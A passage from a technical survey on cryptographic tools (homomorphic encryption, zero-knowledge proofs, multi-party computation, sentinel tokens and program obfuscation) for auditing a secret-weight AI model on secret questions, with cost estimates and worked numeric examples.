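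The missing property is circuit privacy, which Kluczniak and Santato describe in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* as the requirement that a ciphertext reveal nothing about the computation that produced it. The formal definition resembles the one for zero knowledge. It requires that someone who knows only the key and the correct answer could produce a ciphertext that nobody can distinguish from the developer's.

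The usual way to provide it is noise flooding, which adds the extra noise described earlier. The noise must be large enough to hide the leftover information but, as *XONN* (2019) notes, small enough for the result to decrypt correctly. In the toy scheme, the leftover noise was 29. If the developer adds a random number from a range 29 million wide, the leftover noise shifts that range by only one part in a million, so the auditor learns almost nothing from the total. But the toy scheme tolerates noise only up to 50, so it would need a modulus hundreds of thousands of times larger.

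Some systems use weaker protection. In SAFHIRE, the server computes each linear layer under encryption, shuffles the outputs and returns them to the client, who decrypts them and applies ReLU. The shuffling and the ordinary decryption noise were together supposed to hide the weights. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) presents an attack that lets a client learn enough to identify the model and its ancestry, and to copy it more easily. Adding enough noise to stop the attack makes the results useless.

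### Proving operations on ciphertexts

To convince the auditor, the developer can commit to the weights and prove a statement about ciphertexts:

*I know weights W that match C, and the encrypted computation with W turns ciphertext c into ciphertext d.*

Both parties already have *c* and *d*, so the developer can prove this without the key. In the toy scheme, the proof would show that 5 × 123 − 3 × 250 = 865 and 5 × 395 − 3 × 647 = 34, both modulo 1000.

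Real ciphertexts make this much harder. Each half is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients and takes up 100 to 600 kilobytes, according to Cascudo and colleagues. These polynomials form a ring in which some elements have no inverse, just as no integer times 2 gives 1 modulo 1000. Most proof systems need a field, and simulating one ring operation takes many field operations.

The developer also divides and rounds ciphertexts to control their scale and noise. The prover has to show that every coefficient was rounded correctly, even if the ciphertext holds only a few useful numbers. Bootstrapping is a long series of such operations, and an encrypted run of Llama-3-8B needs thousands of bootstraps.

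Cascudo and colleagues designed a proof system that works directly in the ring. Their 2025 version had to commit to data thousands of times larger than the ciphertexts to check the rounding. The new version checks the coefficients without unpacking them into a longer list. They tested it on three networks with two hidden layers, which use squaring as the non-linear function. Checking the rounding for the largest network took just under six minutes on one processor thread. They estimate that the 2025 version would need at least 80 minutes on 48 threads.

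The smallest network has about 1,500 weights, and its rounding check took 84 seconds, or only 0.02 seconds for each of the 4,096 inputs the encrypted run handles at once. But these networks are too shallow to need bootstrapping, and the team estimated the time for other parts of the proof from separate benchmarks. The system doesn't hide the weights yet. The team leaves circuit privacy and zero knowledge to future work but expects standard techniques to provide both.

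Another approach is to run the prover under encryption. The auditor then decrypts both the answer and a proof about the underlying numbers, which are much smaller than the ciphertexts. However, only the key holder can check the proof, and the method doesn't work with approximate schemes such as CKKS. A developer who learns which proofs the auditor accepted may also be able to use that information in an attack.

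*Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach with exact encryption schemes. In tests on computations with 17 billion operations, the server took 21 to 33 times as long with the proof as with FHE alone, and the proofs were 52 to 54 megabytes. A variant with larger proofs took 10 to 14 times as long as FHE alone. An earlier version of the system had a soundness bug, which the team disclosed in May 2026 along with an attack that exploits it.

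Proving times for exact schemes have fallen quickly. *Lasagne* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 6 to 12 minutes for about a million operations on one processor core, and gives 2.27 and 9.26 hours for two earlier systems.

### A rough estimate of the combined slowdown

If a developer simply stacks the two tools, the prover has to prove every operation of a computation that encryption has already made thousands of times larger. The slowdowns therefore multiply. The estimate below uses GPU time on an H100, compared with a busy plain server, and takes the slowdowns of TurboFHE and FlashProve:

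Encryption: about 23,000 times

Proof: about 130 times

Both: 23,000 × 130 ≈ 3 million times

This assumes that proving an encrypted operation takes 130 times as long as performing it. The true ratio could be lower, because FHE already uses exact modular arithmetic, or higher, because rounding and bootstrapping are hard to prove. Laminate's measured ratio of 10 to 33 would give a combined slowdown of about 230,000 to 760,000 times, but Laminate doesn't support CKKS.

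Suppose the auditor has 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens each for a model with 8 billion weights, and needs only one output token per question. Running the questions under encryption, without a proof, would take 26 hours on one H100. Adding the proof would take 11 to 36 days at Laminate's ratio and 142 days at FlashProve's. At $3 an hour, 142 days would cost about $10,000, which an auditor could afford. The larger obstacle is that nobody has built such a prover for a language model.

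Written replies would take far longer. Sylph needs about 264 seconds of GPU time per encrypted reply token. At that speed, and with a 130-fold overhead for the proof, 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would take more than a century of GPU time. The auditor would probably find it easier to write new questions for each model and use an ordinary zero-knowledge proof.

### Proofs for encrypted matrix products

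Proving a single matrix product is much easier. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang, 2026) presents a scheme in which a server multiplies a public matrix by a client's encrypted list of numbers and proves that the result is correct. The server only scales and adds ciphertexts, so it doesn't need bootstrapping.

The scheme turns each weighted sum into a product of polynomials. Take the weights 2 and 3, the inputs 1 and 6, and a ring in which Y² = −1. Writing the weights as 2 − 3Y and the inputs as 1 + 6Y gives

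(2 − 3Y)(1 + 6Y) = 2 + 9Y − 18Y² = 20 + 9Y

The constant term, 20, is the weighted sum 2 × 1 + 3 × 6. In the real scheme, the inputs are encrypted and the polynomials are much longer.

The proof then switches from the ring to a field. The rule Y² = −1 holds only in the ring, so the prover supplies a correction term that makes the equation true for ordinary polynomials:

(2 − 3Y)(1 + 6Y) = 20 + 9Y − 18(Y² + 1)

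The verifier replaces Y with a random number, say 4. The left side is −10 × 25 = −250, and the right side is 56 − 306 = −250. In a large field, a false claim would almost certainly fail this check, as it would with the random challenges in sumcheck. Each polynomial is now a single number, so the prover can use sumcheck as it would for any other matrix product.

Tremblay Thibault and colleagues report that proving took 0.57 seconds for the smallest matrix they list and 102 seconds for one 256 times as large. The proof grew only from 183 to 250 kilobytes. Once the matrix reaches 128 by 256, the client spends less time encrypting, checking and decrypting than it would spend multiplying by the unencrypted matrix itself. These dimensions appear to count blocks of 1,024 numbers, so that size is probably about 33 million weights, similar to one large matrix in a language model. Proving a product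 with a matrix twice that size took 25 seconds. At that rate, proving the matrix products for a single token would take about 50 minutes in a model with 8 billion weights.

The auditor's case also requires secret weights. *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof for computations that combine one party's encrypted inputs with another's private, committed values. The proof works only if the computation never multiplies two encrypted values, so it covers a linear layer but not attention or the polynomials that replace non-linear functions.

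The auditor could decrypt each layer's output and compute the non-linear functions, but would then see the inputs and outputs of every linear layer. With enough of these pairs, the auditor could find the weights by simple regression. In *CRISP*, Fang, Zheng and Gu tried this on one layer of an image network and recovered its weights almost exactly.

If the weights are public, the auditor can avoid FHE. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the client adds a random-looking mask to each input before sending it. The server multiplies the masked input by the weights, and the client subtracts the mask's share of the result. The client builds each mask from about 150 columns of a fixed matrix. It already has the products of those columns with the weights, so the subtraction takes little work. A variant of Freivalds' check catches wrong results. For a matrix 16,384 numbers wide,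 the client's work takes 7 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the full product, and the server does only the ordinary multiplication.

Maverick needs a message exchange for every matrix product, and the client has to store large tables and compute attention itself. It would still be much better than FHE for an auditor who wants to ask an open model secret questions on rented hardware.

### Checking private inference with secret tokens

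*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) proposes using privacy to verify inference. The user inserts three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the question, and sets the attention so that the sentinels and the question don't affect each other. The sentinels come from a public list of tokens for which a trusted party has already computed the model's output scores. Encryption prevents the provider from telling which tokens are sentinels. If the provider's scores for the sentinels match the precomputed ones, the user concludes that the provider ran the right model.

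Three sentinels add about 2% to the work for a 128-token question. The check is also sensitive to small changes in the model. When the same model ran under different conditions, the scores differed by at most 10.9 in total. A single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471, and switching to another model in the same family changed them by more than 300,000.

But the sentinels can reveal tampering only at their own positions. With 100 question tokens and three sentinels, a provider who tampers with one position has a 97% chance of missing all three sentinels. The last position usually matters most, because its scores determine the first word of the reply.

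To close this gap, a second version adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the question's tokens, and the user checks whether a small predictor can recover the pattern at every position. The predictor is right about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, the user would wrongly reject 72% of honest 128-token runs because of at least one prediction error. Accepting a few mismatches would again leave room for tampering. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both the wrongful rejections and the room for tampering.

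FHE would make the check less sensitive. The 471-point difference from fine-tuning is spread over about 385,000 scores, so it averages just over 0.001 per score. The polynomials in encrypted inference could easily cause errors of that size. Sentinels would probably still detect a different model, but not a slight change to the right one.

The protocol also assumes public weights. A developer with secret weights could prove the list's scores once, in zero knowledge, and the auditor could then reuse the list for many encrypted tests. This combination would be practical, but the auditor would still have only statistical evidence about the answers to the real questions.

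### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. It requires much less computation than FHE, but the parties have to exchange messages throughout.

Many protocols split each secret number into random-looking shares. For example, the auditor could split 3 into 40 and 64, which add up to 3 modulo 101, and give one share to each of two computers. To multiply the secret by a public weight of 5, each computer multiplies its own share by 5 modulo 101, which gives 99 and 17. These add up to 15 modulo 101, which is 3 times 5. Neither computer learns the 3 unless they combine their shares. Multiplying two secret numbers, or applying a non-linear function, takes extra messages or material prepared in advance.

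Pal and colleagues ran their second protocol on SIGMA, a two-party system for GPUs, with Llama-2-7B and a 131-token prompt. The first output token took 22 seconds and 100 tokens took about 38 minutes, and these times were almost the same on a local network and a slower long-distance one. Without the protocol, an A100 at half its peak speed would process the prompt in about 0.012 seconds, so the protocol takes about 1,900 times as long. It was about 15 times faster than zkLLM, but FlashProve has since proved one output token of a much larger model, after a 1,024-token prompt, in about 59 seconds, although it doesn't hide the question from the provider.

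Many of these protocols are secure only if both parties follow the rules. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a cheating client recovered all of a model's weights with far fewer queries than ordinary copying attacks need. Their system, CRISP, adds checks on the client and uses up to 94% less communication than an earlier system with the same aim. But it assumes the server's operator will behave honestly to protect their reputation. An auditor can't assume that when the operator is the developer under investigation.

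## What would obfuscating a network achieve, and how far off is it?

Obfuscation is a way of "hiding the code, not the data" (Buterin, 2026, *Obfuscation*), so the developer could give the auditor the model itself while keeping its weights unreadable. The auditor would run it on secret questions, using a computer with no outside connection, and read the answers directly. Anyone who has an obfuscated program can run it and read the output without a key, whereas under FHE the answer can be read only with the customer's key.

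Nobody can yet obfuscate a neural network, or anything close to one. The largest obfuscated program with published performance figures appears to be a pattern matcher that reads 80 bits of input.

### Black-box obfuscation

Ideally, someone with a copy of an obfuscated program would learn no more than if they could only send inputs to the program on a remote server and read the outputs. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation.

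In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve it for every program. Their argument uses the one thing that a remote user never gets, the program's code. Take two secret random numbers, α and β, each 128 bits long, and a program with two modes:

- In mode 1, the user enters a number. The program outputs β if the number is α, and 0 otherwise.
- In mode 2, the user enters the code of another program. The first program runs that code in mode 1 on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

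A remote user who doesn't know α and β can't tell the program from one that always outputs 0, because each attempt has a negligible chance of producing anything else. But anyone who has the file, however scrambled, can enter it into its own mode 2 and get a 1. If mode 2 outputs α and β instead of 1, that person learns all the program's secrets. The full proof also covers programs whose input is too short to hold their own code, by letting the user run the code on encrypted bits, one gate at a time.

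The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but its proof uses a contrived program that behaves nothing like a neural network. Apon, Huang and colleagues note in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* that black-box obfuscation may still be possible for some kinds of program, such as those that output 0 on almost every input. It is an open question whether the weights of a language model can be obfuscated this way.

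Even a perfectly obfuscated model reveals information through its answers. Goss, Jackson and Skryzalin (2020), in *Securing machine learning models*, point out that someone who knows a model is a linear regression with *n* inputs can reconstruct it from *n* input-output pairs. A model with 4,096 inputs would take 4,096 queries, which is a serious problem for any plan to obfuscate only a network's linear layers. Deep networks are harder to copy, but Goss and colleagues expect that enough queries would allow a close imitation of most models. A company that runs its own service can limit each customer's queries, but it can't do this with an obfuscated file, because customers can always start again from a fresh copy that has no record of earlier queries.

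### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Since 2001 most research has aimed for indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart:

if |P₀| = |P₁| and P₀(x) = P₁(x) for every x, then Obf(P₀) ≈ Obf(P₁)

This guarantee seems weak. If a company swaps two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, the file changes but the network computes the same function. In this case, iO guarantees that nobody can tell which order the company used, but that information has little value. iO is also easy to achieve with unlimited time, as *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains. The obfuscator looks at all circuits of the same size that compute the same function and outputs the one that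 comes first in alphabetical order.

But iO can still hide a secret. Suppose a program contains a message *m* and a 256-bit number *y*. When the user enters *x*, the program outputs *m* if *G*(*x*) = *y* and 0 otherwise, where *G* is a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a 128-bit input into 256 bits that look random. The maker picks a secret password *s* and sets *y* = *G*(*s*), so anyone with the password can get the message.

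The obfuscated file hides *m* from anyone without the password. If the maker had instead chosen *y* at random, nobody without the password could notice the difference, because the outputs of *G* look random. But *G* has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values of *y*, so a random *y* is almost certainly not an output of *G*. The program would then output 0 whatever the user entered, just like a program of the same length that doesn't contain *m*. By iO, nobody can tell the obfuscated versions apart. An attacker who could extract *m* from the real file could therefore tell it from a file without *m*, which is impossible if *G* and the obfuscation are secure.

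The password program is a simple case of witness encryption, in which anyone who can prove a chosen statement can read the message. Witness encryption may become practical long before iO does. *Stanford Professor’s Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin More Anonymous* (Torpey, 2026) describes Praxis, a scheme published in November 2026 whose developers say it can run on an ordinary laptop. But witness encryption hides a message and can't run a hidden program.

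### A network that signs its answers

An obfuscated program could also certify its own outputs. Suppose it contains the weights *W* and a signing key *k*. When a user enters a question *x*, the program computes the answer *y* and signs the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In common schemes, the signature is 64 bytes long and checking it takes well under a millisecond. A FlashProve proof is about 300,000 times as large and takes much longer to check. The checker doesn't need to trust the person running the program, because that person can't read the key or make the program sign anything but its real output.

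iO is strong enough to protect the key. Pick any false pair, meaning a question with an answer that the network would not give. With some signature schemes, the maker can "puncture" a key so that it signs everything except that one pair. A program with the punctured key behaves exactly like the original, since neither would ever sign the false pair. Nobody can tell the two obfuscated files apart, and nobody can use the punctured key to forge the missing signature. So nobody can forge it from the real file either.

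This argument doesn't apply to the weights, because different weights generally give different answers. For the weights, iO guarantees only that the obfuscated file reveals no more than any other program of the same size and behaviour would. If some version of the network hides its weights, then iO hides them too, provided the company first pads the program to that version's size. But nobody has proved that such a version exists.

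The signatures also depend on who made the program. If the provider made it alone, the provider knows *k* and can sign any answer without running the network. A customer can't look inside the file to check what it does, and obfuscation can also conceal undesirable behaviour from a verifier. The maker therefore has to prove, in zero knowledge, a statement such as

*I know W, k and random numbers r such that obfuscating the signing program for W and k, using r, gives this file. W matches the commitment C, and k matches the public key.*

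One such proof would cover every answer the program gives, whereas FlashProve needs a new proof for each request. But that one proof would have to verify the whole obfuscation process, which takes far more computation than a forward pass. It also wouldn't show that the maker had deleted the key. To solve that, several parties could create the program together, as in the ceremonies that generate public parameters for some proof systems. The developer and a few rival auditors could do this once for each model.

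### Obfuscating only the decryption step

In 2017 Dan Boneh, Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wu proposed a design that runs the network under FHE and obfuscates only the decryption step. The developer publishes the encrypted weights, and the user runs the network on them to get an encrypted answer. A small obfuscated program containing the decryption key then decrypts the answer.

Without a further check, a user could also use that program to decrypt the weights. The user therefore has to attach a short proof that the ciphertext came from running the network on the encrypted weights and some input. The obfuscated program checks the proof and decrypts the ciphertext only if the proof is valid. The size of the obfuscated program doesn't depend on the size of the network.

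But the user has to run the network under FHE and prove every step. By the earlier rough estimate, that takes between 230,000 and 3 million times as much GPU time as a plain run. The slowdown would be at least that large even if the obfuscated check took no time.

Someone still has to obfuscate the small program directly. When Boneh and colleagues wrote, the usual method was to turn the program into a chain of matrices. For example, a program that tells whether two input bits differ keeps track of two states. Each bit selects either the identity matrix, which leaves the states alone, or the swap matrix, which exchanges them. The product of the two matrices is the identity if the bits are equal and the swap matrix if they differ.

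To disguise the matrices, the obfuscator picks a random invertible matrix *R*, multiplies the matrices for the first bit by *R* on the right, and multiplies those for the second by its inverse on the left. With R = [[2, 3], [5, 7]], the inverse is [[−7, 3], [5, −2]], and the user gets these four matrices:

| | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | [[2, 3], [5, 7]] | [[5, 7], [2, 3]] |
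| Second bit | [[−7, 3], [5, −2]] | [[3, −7], [−2, 5]] |

For the input 1, 0, the user multiplies [[5, 7], [2, 3]] by [[−7, 3], [5, −2]]. *R* and its inverse cancel, leaving the swap matrix [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which means the bits differ.

Anyone can still see that the two matrices for the first bit have the same rows in a different order, so the obfuscator puts every entry into a graded encoding. As with FHE, anyone can add and multiply the hidden numbers, but with a graded encoding anyone can also test whether the final result is zero. The encoding allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. Boneh and colleagues estimated that their small program would need about 4,000 at a security level of 80 bits. With the same kind of encoding, a general circuit 100 gates deep would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ multiplications in a row.

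### The largest programs so far

The table gives the costs of the first obfuscator of this kind and of the one that appears to have handled the largest programs.

| Program | Input | Time to obfuscate | Size | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apon and colleagues, password check | 16 bits | 7 hours | 31 GB | 3 hours |
| Halevi and colleagues, pattern matcher with 100 states | 80 bits | 23 days | 9 TB | Under 25 minutes |

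Apon and colleagues built the first implementation of cryptographic obfuscation in 2014. They obfuscated a program that compares its input with one secret 16-bit number, and ran it on a machine with 32 processor cores. The security level was 52 bits, far too low for real use.

*Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding* (Halevi, Halevi and colleagues, 2017) describes an implementation that obfuscated programs that read 20 symbols of four bits each and move between about 100 states. Such a program could check whether the input contains any of 100 secret strings. Without obfuscation, it would take 20 table lookups, or roughly 100 nanoseconds, so the obfuscated version is around 15 billion times slower. Halevi and colleagues note that another team had earlier obfuscated a simpler program, an 80-bit password check. Halevi's team didn't expect any implementation of the schemes then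 available to handle much larger programs than their own.

Even this result required leaving out a safeguard that would have made everything hundreds of times larger. Without it, an attacker can use the matrix for 0 at one step and the matrix for 1 at another step that reads the same input bit, making the program compute something its maker never intended. The obfuscator is therefore secure only for programs that read each input symbol once. In a neural network, every neuron in the first layer reads the whole input, so this obfuscator couldn't protect one even if it were fast enough.

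The security of graded encodings was also poorly understood. Only three candidates existed, and Halevi and colleagues wrote that researchers were discovering new attacks on such schemes all the time, although none applied to their own version.

### Obfuscation from well-studied assumptions

In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, removed the need for graded encodings. They proved that iO exists if four older assumptions hold in a strong form:

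- Learning with errors, the assumption behind FHE, is hard.
- A related problem is also hard, in which most of the equations are exact but a small fraction have random results.
- There are pseudorandom generators so simple that each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
- A version of the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard in certain elliptic-curve groups.

Cryptographers had studied all four for years. But a large quantum computer could easily solve the Diffie–Hellman problem, so the construction isn't secure against one (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025, *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*).

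The construction first builds functional encryption, in which each key is tied to a function *F*. Someone who uses that key on an encryption of *x* learns *F*(*x*) and nothing else, whereas an ordinary decryption key reveals the whole message.

A standard method then turns functional encryption into obfuscation. The maker encrypts the program together with an empty input. The first key turns this ciphertext into two new ones, both containing the program, one with the input 0 and the other with the input 1. The user keeps the one that matches the first bit of the real input and applies the next key, which adds another bit. After the last bit, a final key runs the program on the complete input and reveals the output.

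This construction is slow because each key has to produce a fresh encryption, so the encryption algorithm has to run inside the encrypted computation once for every input bit. Buterin puts the running time above λ¹⁰, where λ is the security level in bits, usually 100 or 120. With λ = 100, that is 10²⁰ operations. An H100 at half its peak speed would finish that many in a little over two days, but λ¹⁰ is only a loose lower bound. Buterin (2026) says in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, the next essay in the series, that running one of these schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, gave a figure of several days for fairly simple calculations, which fits the earlier matrix-based programs better than this construction.

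### Diamond iO

Diamond iO replaces the repeated encryption with matrix products. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, start from an encoding of a single bit *m*:

s(B − mG) + e

Here *s* is secret, *e* is a small error, and *B* and *G* are public matrices. A user who knows the bits can combine their encodings to run any circuit on them. The matrix *B* for the result depends on the circuit but not on the input, so the maker can publish a decryption aid that works for only one circuit. This serves the same purpose as the proof check in the design by Boneh and colleagues, because a user who runs a different computation gets the wrong matrix.

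The circuit runs the hidden program under FHE and decrypts the result. The user sees the program only as an FHE ciphertext and gets the FHE key only inside encodings.

The hardest part is giving the user encodings of an input that the maker doesn't know in advance. The maker can't just publish encodings of both 0 and 1 for each position. In a toy version with *s* = 17, *B* = 40 and *G* = 10, and errors of 2 and −1, the two encodings are

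for 0: 17 × 40 + 2 = 682

for 1: 17 × 30 − 1 = 509

Their difference is 173. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives 17, the secret.

Diamond iO avoids this by using a different secret for every possible input. For 64 input bits there are 2⁶⁴ secrets, far too many to list, so the maker publishes two matrices for each bit position, 128 in all. The user starts from a published vector and multiplies it by the matching matrix for each input bit in turn. From the result, the user gets an encoding of the input under that input's own secret. According to Buterin, cryptographers first used this chain of matrices to run entire programs, which turned out to be insecure. Diamond iO uses it only to prepare the input.

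The basic scheme works only for programs whose outputs look random. To obfuscate an ordinary program, the maker combines each output with a hash of the input. If the true output is 1011 and the hash is 0110, the maker flips the output's bits wherever the hash has a 1, which gives 1101. The user computes the same hash and flips the bits back. The security proof for this step assumes an idealised hash function, which no real hash function quite matches.

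Suegami and colleagues estimate that their method makes the step from functional encryption to obfuscation at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That step now takes less than 10⁻³¹% of the total running time, and decryption in the functional encryption scheme takes nearly all the rest. Buterin describes the total as "planetary" instead of galactic, which seems too optimistic, because if the faster step took even one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, about two million times the age of the universe.

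Diamond iO also relies on newer assumptions. One is evasive LWE, a variant of learning with errors (LWE). Roughly, it is the assumption that publishing matrices like the ones in the chain is harmless as long as everything a user could compute with them looks random. In the slides for *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) acknowledges attacks on evasive LWE as used in an earlier scheme and proposes two ways to prevent them. Another assumption, all-product LWE, is new. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that all current candidate obfuscation schemes based on lattices, the mathematics behind LWE, need new assumptions, many of which are known to be false.

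The software Suegami presented in 2025 covered only part of the design. It could do only linear operations on FHE ciphertexts, it hid a fixed key rather than a whole program, and its security settings may have been too low. *Machina iO*, a roadmap from the Ethereum Foundation research group PSE, set the goal of demonstrating obfuscation for 64 input bits at the Devcon conference in 2026, or at least estimating what hardware it would need.

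### Local mixing

Local mixing takes a circuit of logic gates and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing, until the original structure is lost. It uses no lattices or elliptic curves. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, borrowed the idea from statistical mechanics, the physics of how large systems lose their initial order.

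For example, suppose three wires carry bits *a*, *b* and *c*, and a gate can flip one wire whenever another carries a 1. These two sequences of gates have the same effect:

- Flip *b* if *a* is 1, then flip *c* if *b* is 1.
- Flip *c* if *b* is 1, then flip *b* if *a* is 1, then flip *c* if *a* is 1.

If *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0, both sequences end with all three wires at 1. An obfuscator can replace the shorter sequence with the longer one, then regroup the new gates with their neighbours and make further replacements.

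Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, explains why these gates have to be reversible, so that their input can be worked out from their output. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a long random chain of AND gates destroys nearly all the information, while one made of reversible gates can behave like a cipher. Making a circuit reversible takes extra gates and wires. A two-bit adder, for example, grows from 8 gates to 16, on 14 wires. The obfuscator then has to stop users from running the circuit backwards or setting the extra wires to values that reveal its workings.

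Canetti and colleagues show how to build iO for all circuits from an obfuscator that works only for random circuits of limited length. But no proof links the security of local mixing itself to a well-known hard problem. Confidence would have to come from years of failed attacks, as it did for today's hash functions. Buterin calls the approach a "wild and risky bet" and notes that many earlier attempts to hide keys in scrambled code have failed. Attackers have already had some success against local mixing. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* is a first-hand account of cracking one implementation for a prize.

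### Compared with one transformer layer

One layer of Llama-3-8B has about 218 million weights, so it does about 218 million multiplications for each token, not counting attention. An 8-bit multiplication and the addition that follows take roughly 500 logic gates. The layer therefore needs about 100 billion gates per token, and the whole model 32 times as many.

Halevi and colleagues' pattern matcher runs in 20 steps, each taking about 75 seconds and 450 gigabytes of storage. If an obfuscated multiplication needed only one such step, the layer would take about 500 years per token and fill almost 100 million terabytes. Both estimates are far too low, because a multiplication is more complicated than a step of the pattern matcher, and longer programs need larger encodings.

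*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) summarises how the size of an obfuscated program grows in different constructions. For the early ones, an improved bound for a formula with *s* gates is proportional to *s*⁵. With 100 billion gates, *s*⁵ is 10⁵⁵, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Later constructions produce an output only twice the size of the circuit, plus a term that depends on the circuit's depth, its input length and the security level. That term makes them impossible to run. In the newest, the size grows only with the secret part of the program, but a language model's secret part is its weights, which make up nearly all of the model.

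Input length is a separate obstacle. Each token in Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary of 152,064 entries takes 18 bits to encode, so the 64-bit input on PSE's roadmap would hold three tokens. FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens would take more than 18,000 bits.

Boneh and colleagues proposed obfuscating only a proof check and a decryption step, which avoids the problem of the layer's size. But this requires proofs that are much simpler to check than today's. FlashProve's verifier runs for 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, or tens of billions of instructions, so obfuscating it would be at least as hard as obfuscating the layer. PSE planned to start work on a suitable proof check in the last quarter of 2026.

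## Why obfuscate only the linear parts of a network?

Obfuscating a whole transformer layer is far from feasible, so one fallback is to obfuscate only the linear layers. They contain nearly all of a model's secret numbers and account for nearly all of its arithmetic. Multiplying one token's list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 16.8 million multiplications, while applying ReLU to the outputs takes 4,096 comparisons.

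Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, count about 202 million multiplications by weights per token in each layer of Llama 2 7B. Attention adds 8,192 multiplications for every token in the text so far, so it needs more than the linear layers only beyond about 24,700 tokens. For the last token of a 1,024-token text, attention takes 8.4 million multiplications. Non-linear functions act on only about 52,000 numbers for that token: 11,008 in the activation function, 8,192 in the two normalisations and 32,768 attention scores.

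Linear layers also suit cryptography because, as in Maverick, someone can multiply disguised data and remove the disguise afterwards. If *r* is a random mask, then

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr

and anyone who knows *Wr* can subtract it. Non-linear functions have no such rule. With *x* = −3 and *r* = 5, ReLU(*x* + *r*) is 2, while ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*r*) is 5. The hope is therefore to protect the many multiplications cheaply and use slow cryptography only for the few non-linear steps.

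### Reading the weights off the outputs

Anyone who can run a linear layer and see its outputs can work out its weights. For the matrix [[2, 3], [5, 7]], the input (1, 0) gives (2, 5), the first column, and (0, 1) gives (3, 7), the second. In the same way, 4,096 queries reveal all 16.8 million weights of a 4,096 × 4,096 layer. This attack doesn't require reading the code, so obfuscating the layer alone can hide at most how the program applies the matrix, such as the order of its multiplications.

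The attacker doesn't need to choose the inputs. Suppose they only know that (1, 6) gave (20, 47) and (4, 2) gave (14, 34). The first row of weights must satisfy

w₁ + 6w₂ = 20

4w₁ + 2w₂ = 14

and the only solution is 2 and 3. Ordinary text works just as well, provided the attacker can see what enters and leaves the layer.

Hiding a linear layer's outputs isn't enough if an attacker can see the outputs of the non-linear function that follows. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attacker can work back from those to the function's inputs, which are the linear layer's outputs. With ReLU, for example, every positive output is equal to its input.

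The intermediate results therefore have to stay masked or encrypted throughout, and the non-linear functions need their own protected mechanism. Obfuscation then adds little. If the masks are fixed matrices, the masked layer is still a linear map, which a user could also recover. The company might as well publish the masked matrix, and the weights would be only as safe as the masks. If the program instead decrypts its input and encrypts its output, it is no longer linear, because decryption involves rounding, and it loses the structure that made it efficient to obfuscate.

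### Function-hiding inner products

Each output of a linear layer is an inner product, or weighted sum. Inner-product encryption is functional encryption for such sums, with one key for each list of weights *w*. The function-hiding version also hides *w* from the key holder.

A toy version uses a secret invertible matrix *R* = [[1, 2], [1, 3]], whose inverse is [[3, −2], [−1, 1]]. For the weights (2, 3), the owner computes *wR* = (5, 13) and hands it out as the key. For the input (1, 6), the owner computes *R*⁻¹*x* = (−9, 5) and hands it out as the ciphertext. *R* and its inverse cancel in the product:

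5 × (−9) + 13 × 5 = 20 = 2 × 1 + 3 × 6

Real schemes also multiply both lists by random numbers and hide the entries in points on elliptic curves. A pairing, an operation on two such points, multiplies the entries hidden in them. The final sum is hidden in the same way, so the user has to search for it, which is feasible only if the sum is small.

The user sees the resulting sums, so anyone who can get inputs of their choice encrypted can still recover the weights. The method is safe only if the person who computes the sums neither chooses nor learns the inputs, and the user of an obfuscated model does both. The method is also more than a million times slower than computing the plain product. A pairing takes roughly half a millisecond on a processor core, and each weight needs one, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take over two hours per token, compared with a few milliseconds for the plain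 product.

### Secret sharing with preprocessing

Secret sharing comes much closer to computing a linear layer with almost no overhead. Suppose a provider holds the weights (2, 3), a client holds the input (1, 6), and both calculate modulo 101. Before the request, the client picks a random mask *r* = (4, 7), whose weighted sum is 8 + 21 = 29. A secure preprocessing step splits this sum into 50 for the provider and 80 for the client, since 50 + 80 = 130, which is 29 modulo 101.

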